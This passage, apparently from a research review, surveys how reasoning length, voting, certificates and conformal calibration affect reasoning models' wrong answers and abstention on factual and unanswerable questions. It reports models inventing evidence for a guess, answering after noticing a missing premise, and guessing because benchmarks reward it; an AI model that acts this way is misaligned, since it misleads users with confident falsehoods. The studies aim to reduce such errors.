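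Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA. But neither model recalled many more facts. Of the SimpleQA errors that each model avoided by reasoning for longer, Grok-3 mini avoided 93.1% by declining to answer, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided 88.8% that way. Whether errors rose or fell, the change was mainly in how often the model answered.

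The Gemini results are harder to interpret because the models' smallest budget, 256 tokens, often cut the reasoning off. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals at that budget probably came from unfinished reasoning rather than uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer anyway, and a larger budget helped it on FRAMES, where 71.5% of the errors it avoided became right answers.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the length of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B got 30% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when Zhao and colleagues instructed it to answer only when sure, and over 90% wrong when they dropped that instruction.

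Access to a search tool reversed the effect of reasoning for GPT-5 mini. The team tested it on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%, so selective risk fell from about 29% to 13%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by over 10 points.

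### The first few hundred tokens

Those studies all compare less reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues also compared a little reasoning with none or almost none, and the results look quite different. The table gives their SimpleQA results, with coverage and selective risk calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. With reasoning on, these models averaged about 190 to 620 reasoning tokens per question.

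| Model | Wrong answers, off → on | Coverage, off → on | Selective risk, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% → 14.9% | 0.45 → 0.56 | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4% → 40.6% | 0.97 → 0.63 | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% → 48.1% | 0.42 → 0.71 | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5% → 46.3% | 0.61 → 0.72 | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% → 30.0% | 0.81 → 0.33 | 95% → 90% |

GPT-5 improved on every measure. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers halved when it began to reason, then rose by over 15 points between low and high effort.

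Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 19 points more wrong answers with reasoning on, but its answers were no less reliable, because its right answers rose in almost the same proportion. GPT-5's wrong answers on FRAMES also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, while its selective risk fell from about 42% to 19%. A rise in wrong answers is a problem for a decline rule when the additional answers are less accurate than the ones the model already gave, as they seem to be for GPT-5 at high effort on SimpleQA.

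### From a guess to a claim

Zhao and colleagues read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b to see how a refusal becomes an answer. One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities, then declined to answer. At high effort, it tried several years, suggested "maybe in 2005", then wrote that it recalled reading a list of fellows with his name under that year. It ended "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The right answer is 1993, but early in the same chain the model had written that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which would rule out 1993.

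Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. If the reasoning grows from 1,000 tokens to 8,000, the guess still comes later, at token 1,376 instead of token 457, but far more text follows it. The model uses much of that text to repeat the guess or invent support for it.

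In a more controlled study, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. They wrote questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, so that they could check every claim in the reasoning. Chains that ended in a false answer averaged 9.3 passages of explicit reflection and 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 4.4 and 17 in chains that ended correctly. The false chains were longer, but they also had more hedging words per 1,000 tokens, about 26 compared with 16. The doubt appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer. When Lu and colleagues edited false claims out of the reasoning and let the model continue, the false outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases.

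*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning can also help recall, because writing down related facts first can lead a model to the right answer. The study sampled 100 chains per question and used a model with web search to check the facts stated in each. Chains containing a false fact reached the right answer much less often. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the study also compared chains on the same question, and concluded that false facts in the reasoning do encourage wrong answers. Checking the stated facts could therefore help choose among chains, but a system that can search the web might do better to search for the answer.

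### Voting on questions of fact

Sampling more chains had the opposite effect to lengthening a single chain. Zhao and colleagues took majority votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 chains from five models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, and the largest reported gain on SimpleQA was four points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But wrong answers fell for all five models as they added chains, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

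Most of the avoided errors became refusals. On SimpleQA, the share was 73.9% for GPT-5 mini, 79.6% for o3-mini and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of its avoided errors became correct answers.

The likely reason is that the vote counts "I don't know" like any other answer. Suppose three of eight chains decline, two answer 2005, and the other three answer 2004, 2006 and 2008. A single chain would guess five times out of eight, but the vote returns "I don't know" because it has three votes and no year has more than two. This works only if some chains decline and the guesses are spread across different answers.

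For GPT-5 mini, 15 low-effort chains use about 4,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,300 for one high-effort chain on SimpleQA. Voting among the short chains reduced wrong answers by 8 points, while the single long chain increased them by over 15. For questions about obscure facts, a system that may decline should therefore probably use its tokens on several short chains. Zhao and colleagues didn't set a minimum vote share. Doing so might remove more errors, because a plain vote returns an answer with only three votes out of 15 if no other answer has more.

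### A limit on what reasoning can recover

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stays flat. They consider a question with m equally likely answers, where the answers to other questions give no clue to this one. Someone's exact birthday is close to this case. Let I be the information, in nats, that the trained model holds about the right answer. I is 0 if the model learned nothing about the fact and ln m if it learned the fact completely.

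The argument has two steps. First, everything in a chain comes from the question and the model. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, the chain can't contain more information about the right answer than the model does. The same holds for any number of chains and any vote among them. Second, Fano's inequality converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m.

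With 1,000 equally likely answers and no stored information, the bound is 1 − 0.693/6.908 ≈ 0.90, so the model must fail at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since guessing among 1,000 such answers fails 99.9% of the time. For the bound to allow 50% accuracy, the model would need at least 0.5 × 6.908 − 0.693 ≈ 2.76 nats of stored information, or about 40% of what is needed to identify the answer.

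This formula counts a refusal as a failure, so Zhao and colleagues calculate the minimum share of wrong answers by subtracting the highest possible accuracy from the share of questions that the model answers. In the same example, a model that answers 60% of the questions must get at least 50% of all questions wrong. If it answers 10% or fewer, the formula doesn't imply that it must make any errors. The theory therefore explains why extra answers on such questions are mostly wrong, but not why longer reasoning produces extra answers.

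Real questions often don't fit the assumptions. If one answer is much more likely than the others, a model can do well by guessing it. Many questions also require combining facts the model has already learned, and reasoning can help with those, as it did on FRAMES. A search tool adds outside information, so the limit no longer depends only on the model.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits how often the model can be right, but not how well disagreement among its answers can indicate that it is guessing. Suppose a model with no stored information picks evenly among the 1,000 answers. The probability that eight chains all give different answers is about 0.97. The vote share is then 1/8, and the system would decline under almost any threshold.

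Now suppose that the model is still right on only one in 1,000 such questions, but 80% of its chains give the same plausible year. The vote share will be around 0.8. Both cases satisfy the bound. Whether agreement can show that the model lacks the answer depends on how its guesses are distributed, and long reasoning could concentrate them. Althoubi found that long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike when the model's weights are fixed, but on mathematics and multiple-choice questions rather than on recall.

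The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Voting removed errors from every model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that many wrong guesses scatter across different answers. But they ran GPT-5 mini and o3-mini at low reasoning effort, so the result doesn't show whether this holds after long reasoning.

They print two chains for each of two questions, and these illustrate both possibilities. On the Mylopoulos question, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in the low-effort chain and settled on 2005 in the high-effort chain. More chains might well have produced other years. The other question, from FRAMES, is about the main villain of a game released ten years before Tiny Tina's Wonderlands. In both chains, the model assumed that Tiny Tina's Wonderlands came out in 2024, so it looked for a game from 2014. It declined to answer in the low-effort chain and gave a wrong answer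 in the high-effort chain. If the model has stored a wrong date, every chain may start from it, and agreement among the chains won't expose the mistake.

Lu and colleagues readily found false answers that were consistent across samples. They sampled five answers to each question and kept a question as a case of hallucination only if the answers met a strict agreement threshold. In the group of questions without planted errors, 439 of 702 candidates qualified. They designed the questions to reproduce hallucinations, so this isn't an estimate of how often agreement fails in ordinary use. But a rule that declines to answer when the vote share is low would have accepted many of those answers.

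### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

A model may also write in its reasoning that a question can't be answered, and then answer it. *AbstentionBench* tested this across 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises, questions with no known answer, and mathematics and science problems with the context removed. It compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning, s1.1-32B and a 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved.

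The benchmark also tested s1.1 with reasoning budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the budget, but abstention stayed flat on altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend, but varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The grader found more expressions of uncertainty when it was given the reasoning as well as the final answer. But using them to decide when to decline would make the models decline some questions that they should answer, because they express uncertainty on those too. This was a particular problem for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. The grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

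Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models competition problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. They told the models not to add assumptions and to say "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. Even so, abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for the weakest model to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

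Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed chains at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular chains, the model said "I don't know" at one of these points. When they asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, it often explained correctly. That second test is easier to pass because the request reveals that something is wrong and the model gets several chances in each chain. The team got stronger evidence without this hint by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were over 80% accurate.

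Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a grading model to check separately whether a model's reasoning detected that information was missing and whether the model declined to answer. Frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The team then trained two open models with GRPO on problems with missing premises.

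| After GRPO training | Noticed the gap | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Before training, the two models declined 21.1% and 18.6% of these questions. Gu and colleagues emphasise the difference between the rates of noticing and declining, which is 14.2 points for Qwen3 and 12.0 for the DeepSeek model. But if the models declined only when they had noticed the gap, failure to notice was the larger remaining problem, at 22.2 and 35.3 points. A rule that checked the reasoning for signs that the model had noticed the gap would catch cases where it noticed but didn't decline, but would miss those where it never noticed. Gu and colleagues also tried rewards that make a model judge whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it, which nearly eliminated the difference between noticing and declining.

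### Why chains agree on an invented premise

Doubt that appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer has no effect on the vote share. All eight chains could answer £2 to the question about Ana's pens even if six of them mention that the number of pens is missing.

Different chains can also fill a gap in the same way, often because there is an obvious default, such as one pen. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model invents a shipping charge of $9.99 for a product advertised on television. That is an ordinary price, so other chains could easily invent it too. Memorization is another possible cause, because researchers often make unanswerable questions by deleting information from well-known problems, and a model that saw the original in training may restore the missing number on every run.

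False premises can have the same effect. Lu and colleagues wrote a second group of questions that contained factual errors. Of 863 candidate questions, 484 led to false answers that met the agreement threshold, and the model consistently rejected the error in only 92. In some chains the model identified the error, then invented facts that made the premise fit.

For questions like these, the number of chains that mention a missing or false premise should be a better signal than the vote share. Xie and colleagues' early-stopping method already looks for such phrases in a single chain. Results from *AbstentionBench* suggest that the count would need a cutoff set on answerable questions, because reasoning models express doubt on those too.

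### The dispute over confidence

Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning makes models more confidently wrong in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes disagreement about models that have gone through a complete training pipeline. Part of the disagreement arises because some studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, while others compare long reasoning with short.

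Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, testing six reasoning models against their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model stated its confidence on a ten-step scale. The reasoning models did better on all the measures of confidence in 33 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset. The datasets included TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions on which reasoning adds little accuracy. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, against 64.0% for GLM-4, but its stated confidence had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

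One of the pairs was Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, which would isolate the effect of reasoning because the weights are the same. However, the published tables give identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on and for QwQ, a different model, so one row is probably a copying error. Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence. They stopped reasoning models at ten evenly spaced points in the chain and asked the models how confident they were. The stated confidence generally became more accurate as the chain progressed, while accuracy on the questions hardly changed.

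They also removed parts of one model's reasoning and asked again. Cutting the detours, where the model tries an alternative or goes back, raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Considering other answers apparently makes a model's confidence in its own more accurate. But forcing the models to continue after they would have stopped didn't reliably help. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the first few hundred tokens usually helped and later ones often didn't.

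In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the gap grew by more.

They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so the gap equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is direct evidence that longer reasoning can raise confidence in answers that stay wrong. Confidence in right answers may rise as well, so the result doesn't show that confidence becomes worse at ranking answers. But a decline threshold set at low effort would let more errors through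 at high effort.

Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the finished reasoning reduced overconfidence for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made Claude more overconfident.

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, found that models' confidence in their right answers rises with more reasoning, at least in mathematics. They ran two 32B reasoning models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. The system answered only if the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave its final answer, passed a threshold. The models also solved more problems with larger budgets.

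At a high threshold, accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell as the budget grew. Jurayj and colleagues point out that this needn't mean worse performance. Suppose a model gives 3 answers on a short budget, all right, and 15 on a long one, 12 of them right. Selective risk rises from 0 to 20%, but if a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the score rises from 3 to 9. Under this scoring, both models did much better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. These results come from only 30 problems, all of a kind on which extra reasoning is known to help, so they are weak evidence about questions on obscure facts.

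More recent benchmarks mostly find that more reasoning effort makes little difference once a model reasons at all. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests conversations on subjects such as legal cases, finds a clear difference between models with and without reasoning but no consistent benefit from more effort. One possible reason is that models with stronger reasoning write longer answers with more references, each of which can be false.

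*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models were better than other models at declining when asked whether the thing existed. But they invented answers more often when the question assumed it existed and asked for a meaning, date or place. Raising the reasoning effort didn't make this worse, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. That seems to conflict with the 25-point rise Zhao and colleagues found for the same model on SimpleQA. However, in *PhantomBench* the model often reached the token limit before finishing at medium and high effort, so the comparison between effort levels is less reliable.

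*HalluWorld* (2026) includes newer models, but its questions are about a simulated grid world rather than facts from memory. GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum reasoning budget. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its error rate went from 19.7% to 27.1%.

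## Turning vote share into a decline rule with a stated error rate

A system that declines when the vote share is low needs a cutoff, and the experiments so far don't show how to choose one that keeps errors below a stated rate. Two methods guarantee a limit on the chance of an error, but they limit different errors. The first needs no answer key and limits the chance of mistaking another answer for the model's most frequent one. The second uses questions with known answers and limits the chance of giving a wrong answer.

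### How many chains settle the leader

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats the chains on one question as independent draws from a fixed distribution over final answers. The most probable answer would win a vote with unlimited chains. The paper calculates how often a vote among n chains picks a different answer.

Let δ be the gap between the probabilities of the most frequent answer and its closest rival, and let k be the number of possible answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, gives

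probability that the vote picks another answer ≤ (k − 1) × exp(−nδ²/2).

To keep this below ε, it is enough to sample

n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln((k − 1)/ε) chains.

Suppose there are two answers, with true shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so confirming the leader with 95% confidence takes 50 × ln 20 ≈ 150 chains. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, 10 chains are enough. The bound overstates the number needed, since an exact calculation gives just under 70 chains in the first case and three in the second. The bound also grows with the number of possible answers. With 1,000 of them, as on the AIME, a gap of 0.2 requires about 495 chains.

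Halving the gap quadruples the number of chains needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this is unavoidable in the worst case, because with 1/δ² chains or fewer the vote can still fail with a probability that doesn't shrink as the gap does. Sampling many chains from a reasoning model takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-R1-8B uses about 9,800 tokens per chain on GPQA Diamond, so 150 chains take about 1.5 million tokens for one question.

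### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Nobody knows the gap in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a rule that uses the votes themselves to decide when to stop. It works like a series of bets on the leading answer. For example, a score could start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.5 when a chain ends in the leading answer and by 0.5 when it ends in the rival. If the two answers are equally likely, the average factor is 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality shows that, in that case, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however many chains are sampled, so the system can check the score after each one without weakening the guarantee.

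The Martingale Majority Certificate keeps two scores of this kind and repeats three steps:

1. Before drawing a chain, it notes the current leader and runner-up.
2. It draws the chain. A vote for the leader raises both scores. A vote for the runner-up lowers only the score for leader against runner-up, and a vote for any other answer lowers only the score for leader against the rest.
3. If both scores have reached 1/ε, it stops and returns the leader. If the budget runs out first, it reports an abstention.

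The certificate also allows factors other than 1.5 and 0.5. One recommended version averages over all bets in favour of the leader, from an even chance to certainty. After s votes for the leader and none against, each score is then (2^(s+1) − 1)/(s + 1). If the first chain is used only to pick the leader, six more matching chains bring both scores to about 18, and a seventh brings them to 255/8 ≈ 32, past the threshold of 20 for ε = 0.05. The rule therefore needs eight unanimous chains, whereas Adaptive Consistency stops at four.

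In the earlier example, five of eight chains ended in 42 and the others in 40, 44 and 45. If 42 led from the start, its score against the runner-up would be 6.2, but its score against the rest would be only about 0.58. The system would keep sampling, or decline if eight chains were its limit.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the certificate on MATH-500 with two Qwen2.5-Math models, which are older than current reasoning models and write shorter solutions. With ε = 0.1 and a budget of 100 chains, the 7B model used 74.9 chains on average, and its accuracy was 62.2% with or without early stopping. With a budget of 10 chains, it used 9.7 on average. They scored the leading answer even when it had no certificate, so the results don't measure the coverage or selective risk of a system that declines to give uncertified answers.

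The test of the leader against the rest can also be too strict. If a model gives 42 on 30% of its chains and 14 other answers on 5% each, 42 is the most frequent answer. But the answers other than 42 and the runner-up add up to 65%, so the certificate would almost never accept 42. *CITE* (2026) removes this requirement by testing one answer chosen in advance. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead requires the answer to have more than half of the probability. Strictness is less of a drawback for a system that may decline, since it should probably not give an answer with a 30% share anyway.

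The guarantee also has a gap when the leading answer changes. The proof covers the case in which the current leader is never truly ahead in any round. But scores carry over from one leader to the next, so votes for an early leader can help certify a later one. This is unlikely to matter often, because the votes needed to overtake a leader lower the scores. Choosing the candidate answer from a separate set of chains avoids the problem.

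*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) turns vote share into a decline rule with a stated error rate and examines what happens when chains are not independent. Separate runs on one prompt are independent, but chains that branch from a shared opening are not, and a certificate for them applies only to that opening. A certificate for a single question also gives little information about a whole set of questions. On AIME problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's chosen answer passed a test for an absolute majority on 24% of problems, yet that answer's average vote share over all the problems was about 43%.

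### A certified answer can be false

If the right answer is 1993 but a model gives 2005 on 90% of its chains, about a dozen chains would be enough to certify 2005. *CITE* describes its guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness".

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that the error of a vote falls exponentially as chains are added, provided the right answer is the most frequent one. Without an answer key to check that condition, the paper's certificate can justify declining when the model has no settled answer, but it can't detect when a settled answer is wrong.

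### Choosing a threshold from labelled questions

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, use an answer key to set the threshold. Their system samples 16 chains per question and gives each a quality score q. In the main tests, q comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses. The team also tried a judge model's estimate that the chain is correct, and the average log-probability of the chain's own tokens. Each chain gets exp(q) votes, and the confidence in the leading answer is

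weighted vote share = weight of the chains that end in the leading answer / weight of all chains.

If five chains for 42 weigh 1 each and three for 44 weigh 2 each, the share for 44 is 6/11 ≈ 0.55. With equal weights, the formula gives the ordinary vote share.

The system answers when the share is above a threshold. To set it, the team runs the system on n calibration questions with known answers. At each possible threshold, they count the confident errors, which are the questions that the system would answer wrongly. The procedure, called conformal risk control, picks the lowest threshold at which

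(confident errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target error rate. The added 1 allows for the chance that the next question will be an error too. With 200 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the threshold may let through 19 errors.

The rule guarantees that the probability of answering and being wrong is at most α. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have been any of the 201. Drawing all 201 questions at random from the same source ensures this. The model, prompt, sampling and weights must also stay the same, and none of them may depend on the right answer.

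The controlled rate counts errors as a share of all questions, including declined ones, so it is not the selective risk. The two are related by

selective risk = confident-error rate / coverage.

A system that meets a 10% target while answering half the questions can be wrong on 20% of its answers, and a system that declines every question meets any target. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a 10% target and 50 calibration questions, the error rate in one of the team's tests averaged 9.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points between calibration sets. The standard deviation fell to 1.1 points with 500 questions.

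### A worked calibration

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A system samples chains for 200 questions with known answers and sorts the questions by vote share.

| Vote share (invented data) | Questions | Right | Observed accuracy | Errors if the system answers this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 50 | 43 | 86% | 13 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 25 |
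| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 30 | 13 | 43% | 42 |
| below 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 58 |

A 10% target allows 19 errors, so the system answers when the vote share is at least 0.8. It then answers 110 of the 200 questions (coverage 0.55) and gets 13 wrong, which gives a confident-error rate of 13/200 = 6.5% and a selective risk of 13/110 ≈ 12%. Using the exact vote shares instead of bins might allow a slightly lower threshold. A 5% target allows nine errors, so the system answers only the questions on which all the chains agree.

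The accuracy column also gives the probabilities used in Chow's rule. If a wrong answer loses four points, the system should answer where accuracy is above 80%, which gives the same cutoff. But the 86% comes from 50 questions and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it is just over one standard error above 80%.

A 2% target allows three errors, and a threshold can meet it only by declining every question. Any rule that answers at all must answer the unanimous questions, and the leading answer is wrong on six of those. Raising the threshold therefore can't reduce the confident-error rate below 3%, or the selective risk below 6/60 = 10%. Weighting the chains doesn't help, because the leading answer has all the weight when every chain agrees.

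### Error rates and coverage in the tests

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues tested the procedure with small open models on GSM8K, MATH, the hardest level of MATH, and HotpotQA. The table gives averages over 20 random sets of 200 calibration questions, with weights from the reward model.

| Questions and model | Target | Coverage, plain vote | Selective risk, plain vote | Coverage, weighted vote | Selective risk, weighted vote |
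|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10% | 0.84 | 10.4% | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| GSM8K, same model | 5% | 0.65 | 5.8% | 0.80 | 5.1% |
| MATH, hardest level, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 0.50 | 15.6% | 0.55 | 16.8% |
| MATH, hardest level, same model | 5% | 0.39 | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 0.37 | 18.4% | 0.53 | 18.4% |
| HotpotQA, same model | 5% | 0 | none answered | 0.13 | 16.8% |

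The average confident-error rates stayed close to their targets. Across 28 settings at targets of 5% and 10%, the weighted rule exceeded the target in four, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the plain vote never exceeded it. When the threshold was chosen without the added 1, the error rate exceeded the target in 18 settings.

On the hardest MATH problems, a plain vote that answers every question is wrong 46% of the time, so declining removes a large share of the errors. The guarantee can be weak, however. On HotpotQA at the 5% target, the system declines 87% of the questions and still gets about one in six of the answers it gives wrong.

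How much declining helps depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If p is the accuracy of the vote before any declining, and Δ is the share of right answers above the threshold minus the share of wrong ones above it, then

coverage = confident-error rate / (1 − p) + pΔ.

For Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH problems, p is 0.534 and Δ is about 0.64 at the 10% target. With a realised error rate of 9.4%, the formula gives a coverage of 0.20 + 0.34 = 0.54, close to the observed 0.55. A useless score, with Δ = 0, would satisfy the same guarantee at a coverage of 0.20, but the accepted answers would be no more accurate than the full set.

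Weighting mostly raised coverage. When the models answered every question, it changed accuracy little except for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. This fits Althoubi's finding that weighted votes rarely change the answer. Weighting helps partly because a plain vote among 16 chains has at most 16 possible shares, so the threshold often allows fewer errors than permitted.

These tests are limited evidence about long reasoning. The mathematics prompt told the models not to correct themselves or backtrack. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, a 4,096-token limit cut off 27% of all chains and 69% of those on declined questions, so the rule was partly detecting unfinished chains. The main results also contain an uncorrected parsing error. Removing a stray closing tag from the same model's extracted answers raised its majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% to 90.8%.

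### Unanimous errors in practice

The floor from the invented table also appears in real data. All 16 of Qwen3-14B's chains agreed on an answer marked wrong for 35 of 1,300 MATH questions, or 2.7%. A calibration set of 200 questions contains about five of these. A 3% target allows five errors and a 2% target allows three, so the system declined every question in half of the calibration splits with the 3% target and in 90% of them with the 2% target.

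At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct, but the grader rejected them because they were written in a different form from the key, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. Better grading would therefore lower this floor below 1%. On GPQA Diamond, where gpt-4.1 got almost half of its high-agreement answers wrong, the floor is probably much higher, and grading errors are unlikely to explain most of it.

Lowering a genuine floor on the error rate requires a score that can rank one unanimous answer below another. Conformal risk control works with any score, so it could use Del and colleagues' combination of vote share and stated confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical question answering, instead bases abstention on how a consensus formed during deliberation.

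### Labels, chains and similar questions

| | Martingale Majority Certificate | Conformal abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Error it limits | Certifying an answer that isn't the model's most frequent | Answering and being wrong |
| Scope | One question | Average over similar questions |
| Labelled questions | None | At least 1/α − 1, and 200 in the main tests |
| Chains | As many as the vote requires, up to a budget | A fixed number, 16 in the main tests |
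| Main assumption | Independent chains | New questions exchangeable with the calibration set |

The main weakness of conformal abstention is that the questions used to set the threshold must be similar to those the model will face. When Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues set a threshold on GSM8K for a 5% confident-error rate and applied it to MATH, the rate was 15.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 34.1% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B. It was 4.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, whose measured accuracy was similar on both sets. With a threshold set on MATH, Gemma declined every GSM8K question.

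A few new labels can fix this. At a 10% target, 25 labelled MATH questions reduced Gemma's confident-error rate from 40.9% to 6.1%, though it then answered only 19% of the questions. The smallest usable calibration set is nine questions for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer questions, the added 1 alone puts the error estimate above the target, so the system must decline everything.

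Sampling more chains can raise coverage, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between calibration and use. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K at a 10% target, going from four chains to 16 raised coverage from 0.65 to 0.80. Calibration can also handle votes that stop early, as long as the system uses the same stopping rule on the calibration questions. A unanimous vote of four is then treated as being as reliable as such votes were on those questions, whose answers are known.

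## Abstention rewards scored against known answers

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and use an external check to decide whether to accept its answer. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to end a reasoning chain with "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Developers need known answers to the training questions, but after training the system runs only one chain per question, without a vote.

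### Why grading on accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, which is the case λ = 0 in Chow's rule. A model asked for a stranger's birthday does best to name a date, because it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gives partial credit.

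Some guessing starts earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually scores responses the same way the benchmarks do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same two-part argument.

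They propose putting Chow's rule into each question by stating a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for a wrong answer. One model can then do well at every threshold, whereas if the penalty is unstated, the developer has to pick a single trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions.

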